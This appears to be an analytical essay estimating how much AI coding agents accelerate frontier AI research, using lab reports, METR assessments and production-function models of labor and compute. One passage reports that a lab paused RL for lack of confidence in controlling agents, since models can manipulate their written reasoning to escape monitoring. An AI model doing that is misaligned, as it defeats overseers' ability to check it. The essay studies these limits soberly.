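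The effect of a second restriction is clearer. On August 7 OpenAI confined work on Astra to higher-security environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the number assigned to RL on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

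These percentages are enough to calculate how the chips were divided. Suppose Astra-class RL had 100 GPUs before the restriction. It lost 59, and the other models gained about 50. Since that gain was a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 293. Astra-class RL therefore had about a quarter of the total before the restriction, and the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that when new controls are introduced, compute stays valuable and moves to other uses. It found work for 50 of every 59 displaced GPUs within a week, which suggests that researchers had RL runs waiting for chips. OpenAI therefore looks like the lab with a backlog of good tasks, whose progress depends on compute.

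But a lab that was short of good tasks could have done the same thing. The chips were already paid for, so even a run of little value was better than none. The other models could also practice in existing environments, without anyone building new ones. Researchers probably considered these runs less valuable, since they hadn't chosen them while Astra was available. OpenAI reported where the extra GPUs went but not how much the other models improved from them, so we can't tell whether compute was scarcer than good tasks.

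A survey question in the November report gives more direct evidence on scarcity. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents, so losing 30% of compute would hurt about as much as losing 40% of headcount. If output responds to each input with a constant elasticity, a 1% change in compute matters about 1.4 times as much as a 1% change in headcount. This suggests compute is somewhat scarcer, but the difference is too small to call the research compute-limited.

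If a team's output grows no faster than its compute, the same answer, giving up 30% of the compute to keep the agents, implies that the agents raise output by at most 43%. That is far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. The two figures come from different companies, and people answer hypothetical questions badly. Both figures could also be roughly right, because a researcher can do much more work while compute still limits the team's results.

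OpenAI paused RL on its best models because it didn't trust its control over agents in training, an obstacle the premise leaves out. According to Kahn, Pachocki expects general AI progress to be "increasingly" limited by labs' confidence in their monitoring, since models can now manipulate their written reasoning or do without it. Faster coding could help labs build better monitoring, but it would also give them more agents to monitor.

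### How much faster Anthropic says it is moving

In the system card for Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic judged that its overall progress was still well short of twice as fast, with larger gains in carrying out engineering than in research judgment. METR cites the card as an example of estimating what human labor and training compute contributed, which is necessary before crediting the rest to AI. If staff polled by Anthropic reported producing up to four times as much but progress hadn't doubled, either they overestimated their output or something else was limiting the company. Anthropic's own account of review and judgment makes the second explanation plausible, though both could be true.

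The estimates then rose. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report called research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests had stopped registering further gains. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less reassuring. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators. METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

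Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the card for a later Haiku model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports both figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to a detailed summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from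 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of it. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which means a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone. METR also thinks that other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was getting its jump from large-scale reasoning RL a year after OpenAI, that would be one such factor.

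OpenAI's data give a reason to doubt that AI help has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a similar effect should be visible at OpenAI, but experiments per researcher there have barely risen. This argument depends on the two companies working in much the same way, and the number of experiments can stay flat while their quality improves. The disagreement would be easier to settle if both labs published the same measures.

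METR's conclusions are the best support for premise 5 in any lab's record. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR judged that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions. The labor-saving gains so far therefore seem to come from people and agents working together.

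METR had access to data directly relevant to post-training, including metrics on pretraining and RL and the training compute used in each. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including details on bottlenecks, because Anthropic said it could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell which bottlenecks METR examined, or whether post-training sped up more than pretraining.

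## How much faster progress would become

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's records separate post-training from pretraining, so any figure for the effect has to be calculated. The calculation combines how much coding agents increase researchers' output with how much that increase speeds up research if the lab gets no more chips. People disagree more about the second part, so it comes first here.

### How labor and compute combine

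Economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Let $L$ be research labor, $K$ experiment compute and $Y$ the pace of research. The simplest common choice is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y = L^{a} K^{1-a}$$

The pace of research is labor raised to the power $a$ times compute raised to the power $1-a$, where $a$ is labor's elasticity. If $a$ is 0.55, then 1% more labor makes research about 0.55% faster, and doubling labor makes it 46% faster.

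Cobb-Douglas assumes that each doubling of labor helps as much as the last, even in a lab with a million researchers for every chip. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function drops that assumption:

$$Y = \left[a L^{\rho} + (1-a) K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

This formula raises each input to the power $\rho$, takes a weighted average and then undoes the power. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing lab will use $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. At $\sigma = 0$, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labor is useless without extra compute. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and with a fixed number of chips, research has a top speed no matter how much labor is added.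 When $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes, and research has no top speed. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

The table shows how much faster research gets when labor grows and compute doesn't, with equal weights on the two inputs ($a = 0.5$).

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor × 2.5 | Labor × 100 | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6 |
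| 0.83 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.6 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 1.7 | 35 | None |

The elasticity matters enormously if labor grows a hundredfold but very little if it grows 2.5 times. For a speedup as large as agents provide today, the weight on labor matters more than the elasticity. With Cobb-Douglas and 2.5 times the labor, research goes 1.3 times as fast if labor's exponent is 0.3 and 1.9 times as fast if it is 0.7.

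### Two estimates that conflict

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made a first attempt to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the labs responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and researchers must be easy to substitute for each other. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for $\sigma$.

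But research may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. In that case, the relevant quantity is the number of such experiments a lab can afford, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs kept paying for these experiments as if they had no substitute. When experiments are measured this way, the estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

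Both estimates are uncertain. The labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The 2.58 estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which would make labor and compute mild complements instead of substitutes. They nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

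### The case that compute matters less than it seems

Tom Davidson responds to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research with equal weights on compute and labor, that estimate would limit progress to about six times its current speed, even with unlimited superhuman researchers.

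Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that factories are a good guide to automated research. The factory studies cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one, and the median guess was six times faster. Finally, a lab that makes its algorithms twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

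He argues from history against the idea that only frontier-sized experiments count. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he says it didn't.

Davidson concludes that $\sigma$ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute hardly limits progress until labor has grown by several orders of magnitude. The lower end rests on his judgment that a top speed below 30 times the current pace is implausible. He based that judgment partly on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. He admits that a skeptic could accept a low top speed.

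Greenblatt and Lifland support him with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a lab with the same total compute as a real one but fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make far less progress should also expect a lab with an army of fast automated researchers to make far more. The inference is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the benefit of extra labor starts to flatten out well above today's staffing or only a little above it.

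A lab needs only one good route from faster coding to faster AI progress. Davidson thinks that some ways of improving AI depend on compute more than others, and that labs will shift toward whichever makes the best use of plentiful labor. If building post-training environments is such a route, it will account for more of AI progress as coding gets cheaper. But it isn't obviously a low-compute route, since the compute used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself.

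### From eight times the code to 2.5 times the output

The uplift figure comes from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what this implies in a 2026 note, which he presents as his own opinion because others at METR disagree. He treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time coding, and now produce $M$ times as much code and the same amount of everything else, their uplift is:

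$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

The share of 0.5 is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. A share of 0.3 would give an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 0.7 would give 4.3.

If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportion, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because people would then spend all their time on the other half of the job. Code output rose eightfold, so either the proportion can change or much of the extra code is worth little.

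Kwa replaced Cobb-Douglas with a CES function to see how much the flexibility matters. Here $\sigma$ measures how easily code and other work replace each other:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes if code is a poor substitute for other work. In that case, researchers will move their time away from coding, so an eightfold rise in code implies that coding got much more than eight times faster. The time they save on coding goes into other work, which makes up for the lower value of the extra code. The close agreement is partly luck, because the formula is least sensitive to $\sigma$ when output has grown about 7.4 times.

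Agents probably speed up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's basic estimate from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7, with a central figure of 2.5. Wordy code could lower it further. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to write things they would never have bothered with by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other. But if AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise to 3.2.

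Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, guessed with low confidence that Mythos Preview had given Anthropic an uplift of only about 1.55. The median answer in Anthropic's staff poll was about 4. A value of 2.5 is a reasonable middle between these estimates, but it isn't a measurement.

### From uplift to the speed of research

Greenblatt also supplied the exponent that Kwa uses for the last step. He thinks the speed of algorithmic research is roughly labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45, at least for changes of less than thirtyfold. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.8 gives a research speedup of about 1.8, and an uplift of 2.5 gives about 1.7. To double its research speed, a lab would need an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would require agents to do more than 90% of the coding.

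The 0.55 is a judgment, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Two other methods give lower exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab spends its money efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of the spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would imply an exponent of about 0.33 and a speedup of only 1.4. The trade-offs between compute and headcount in OpenAI's staff survey imply an exponent of about 0.41, if the two exponents add up to 1, and a speedup of about 1.5. But both exponents measure the effect of adding people. Making the same people faster is worth more than hiring extra ones, who duplicate each other's work, so 0.33 and 0.41 are probably too low here.

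Faster research doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because part of the progress comes from bigger training runs. Greenblatt estimates this part at about a third, so making research 1.7 times as fast would make AI progress as a whole only 1.4 times as fast.

This is below METR's estimate that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Working backward from METR's figure with Greenblatt's constants gives an uplift of about 3.7, close to the staff poll and well above Kwa's estimate. Either Anthropic's agents help more than the code suggests, or labor contributes more than Greenblatt assumes, or METR credited AI with too much of the acceleration.

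### A worked example with two channels

Suppose, for illustration, that agents do 60% of environment labor five times faster and don't affect the other 40%. The work then takes 0.6/5 + 0.4 = 0.52 of the original time, so environment labor speeds up 1.9 times. The 60% is probably generous for office tasks, where, judging by prices, the software accounts for around 33% to 43% of the spending. If agents sped up only 40% of the labor, environment labor would speed up 1.5 times.

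Now divide research into two channels, post-training and pretraining, and assume that each produces half of the progress. That is roughly the split that Ivanov found for open models. Give both an uplift of 2.5. To represent the claim that post-training is labor-limited and pretraining isn't, set the labor exponent at 0.75 for post-training and 0.4 for pretraining:

$$2.5^{0.75} \approx 2.0 \qquad\qquad 2.5^{0.4} \approx 1.4$$

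Splitting research into two channels gives an average of 1.7, about the same as a single exponent of 0.55, because the two exponents average to nearly that number. The split would matter more with a much larger uplift. At an uplift of 10, the two channels average 4.1, compared with 3.5 for the single exponent.

Premise 3, the claim that good environments set the pace, still matters in this example. If post-training depended on labor no more than pretraining does, both channels would speed up 1.4 times, so the total speedup would be 1.4 times instead of 1.7.

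An uplift of 2.5 may also be too high for post-training. Kwa's figure assumes that researchers can move their time to wherever it is most useful, but writing more code can't replace checking a verifier. If environment labor speeds up by a factor of only 1.9, post-training goes 1.6 times as fast, and the average falls to 1.5.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were. The starting point is 1.72.

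| Assumption | Low value | Speedup | High value | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift (2.5) | 1.5 | 1.27 | 4 | 2.28 |
| Both labor exponents (0.75 and 0.4) | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 2.01 |
| Post-training exponent alone (0.75) | 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.9 | 1.86 |
| Pretraining exponent alone (0.4) | 0.2 | 1.59 | 0.6 | 1.86 |
| Post-training's share of progress (50%) | 25% | 1.58 | 75% | 1.85 |

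The result depends most on the uplift, meaning how much more researchers produce, and then on the exponents. Post-training's share of progress is hard to estimate, but it changes the result by less than 0.15 in either direction. A better estimate of the uplift would therefore help more than a better estimate of that share.

Taking an average assumes a lab can add up the gains from the two channels. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens when AI improves only one of two parts that a model needs. Suppose reaching a given capability level takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute. Reducing one process's compute tenfold cuts the total by 45%, and eliminating it cuts the total by 50%. They call the result a growth spurt, meaning fast progress that stalls until the other part improves. Progress from post-training could stall in the same way if base models stopped improving.

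### Is the speedup already part of the trend?

In a 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt objected to the view, then held by many people, that progress would jump once labs had good RL environments. He argued that each advance feels like a breakthrough to the people working on it, but that together they produce a steady trend. Labs constantly move effort toward whatever looks most promising, so a large shift into environments takes people away from other work that was almost as useful. By his count, only about two advances in 20 years broke far from the trend, and the scale-up of RL wasn't one of them.

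This is a strong argument against a sudden jump from better environments. It is a weaker argument against a speedup from agents that build environments, because the past trend came mostly from human labor, and help from agents adds to that labor. Greenblatt expected this speedup to arrive gradually, with no takeoff threshold. He guessed that engineers take a few days to make a high-quality new class of environments, so agents would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected agents to reach that level in about three years. Naam extrapolated from benchmarks that leading models had reached it by September 2026, about two years earlier than Greenblatt expected. But Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data is much lower, which suggests that agents may still be far from that level in practice.

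The objection also gains force if the uplift stops growing, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues assume, very roughly, that research input and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year, so 1% more input eventually raises efficiency by about 1%. Suppose a lab's uplift rises to 2.5 and stays there. Its research input, and eventually its algorithmic efficiency, is then 1.66 times what it would have been. When efficiency triples every year, a gain of that size takes five and a half months. So a fixed uplift moves progress forward by about half a year, and the pace then returns to the old trend unless the uplift keeps rising.

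Progress could keep accelerating by itself if each better model sped up work on the next one enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by 15% for every point gained on the Epoch index. The best Claude model gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Even if the staff poll's fourfold uplift is right and all of it came in that period, productivity rose by only 9% per point. Kwa's figure of 2.5 times would imply 6%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so it could still reach 15%.

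Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gets a less clear answer from a different model. He finds that for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and to do them with less compute, and both have to happen fast enough. If agents wrote code for environments with less and less compute but couldn't judge a task, people's judgment would remain the bottleneck. Agents that could do everything would make little difference if they needed so much compute that only a few could run.

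Tadepalli thinks historical data suggests that the share of tasks that are automated is growing fast enough for progress to accelerate without limit, and that efficiency gains are close to the threshold. Progress accelerates without limit in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of those with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% of those with the fastest. But his model counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers, and including the compute for experiments and training would lower the 49%.

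### Do the gains spread?

Reed thinks models get good only at what they practice, so he would object that the calculation measures the wrong thing. He points to Mechanize, which describes an environment as a week of one engineer's work to fix one failure seen in a leading model. A lab that builds environments 1.9 times as fast would then fix 1.9 times as many failures a year, but there would be no reason to expect general ability to grow at the same rate. He says RL has been scaling up for well over a year and he still hasn't seen convincing evidence that it generalizes.

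There is some evidence that training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Hu and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics and reasoning, and it improved on a broad academic test. Such a test is still very different from work like negotiating a contract.

Piecemeal learning would strengthen premise 3. If every skill needs its own environments, a lab always has more of them to build, so labor's exponent in post-training should be high. But the list of environments would be very long, and if Reed is right, some of them depend on information that only customers can supply.

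Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. Research can speed up even if only the narrow ones improve. AI could therefore improve faster at coding, mathematics and other work that programs can check, while improving at about the old rate at most office work. If so, 1.7 would be a fair estimate for the skills labs use in their own research and too high for most others.

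### How soon compute becomes the limit

Faster building also makes chips scarce relative to tasks, and the CES formula can show how quickly. If labor's elasticity in post-training starts at 0.75 and $\sigma$ is 0.71, about the figure for manufacturing, then growing labor 2.5 times while compute stays fixed lowers labor's elasticity to 0.68. After a tenfold increase it is 0.54, and after a hundredfold increase 0.32. Labor and compute become equally important when labor has grown about 16 times. If the inputs were harder to substitute, with $\sigma$ at 0.5, that would happen after only a threefold increase.

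So an uplift of 2.5 wouldn't by itself turn post-training from labor-limited to compute-limited, though it would come close in the harsher case. Kwa notes that compute is also tripling every year, which makes labor relatively scarcer. With Greenblatt's exponents, that growth multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year, nearly as much as the effect of a 2.5-fold uplift. If uplift and compute both keep growing, post-training could stay limited by labor for years.

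The greater risk is that compute growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how this would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If compute grew half as fast and labor slowed with it, the horizon would grow half as fast. If labor kept growing at its old rate, the horizon's growth would still drop by about 45%, so growth in the number of human researchers would make up for only a tenth of the loss. The calculation leaves out AI uplift, so it is weak evidence about agents, but it suggests that past progress depended on compute more than an exponent of 0.55 would imply.

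### Experiments that could settle it

Existing data probably can't determine the elasticity, because labs have expanded labor and compute together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and measure what each team achieves. This would be expensive, so they also suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials.

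A large change in labor would distinguish values of $\sigma$ better than a small one. With equal weights, doubling labor on fixed compute makes research 1.33 times as fast if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 1.47 times as fast if it is 2.58. A trial with a few dozen teams could easily miss a difference that small. Multiplying labor by ten makes research 1.8 and 4.6 times as fast, respectively, which would be hard to confuse. A lab can't hire ten times as many researchers for a test, but it can give some teams ten times the token budget.

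To test the claim about post-training, a lab could run the same trial with teams that build environments and with teams that work on pretraining, and score both by how much their work improves the next model. If ten times the agent labor helped the environment teams much more than the pretraining teams, that would be the first direct evidence for premise 3. The managers' survey could make the same comparison with almost no extra work.
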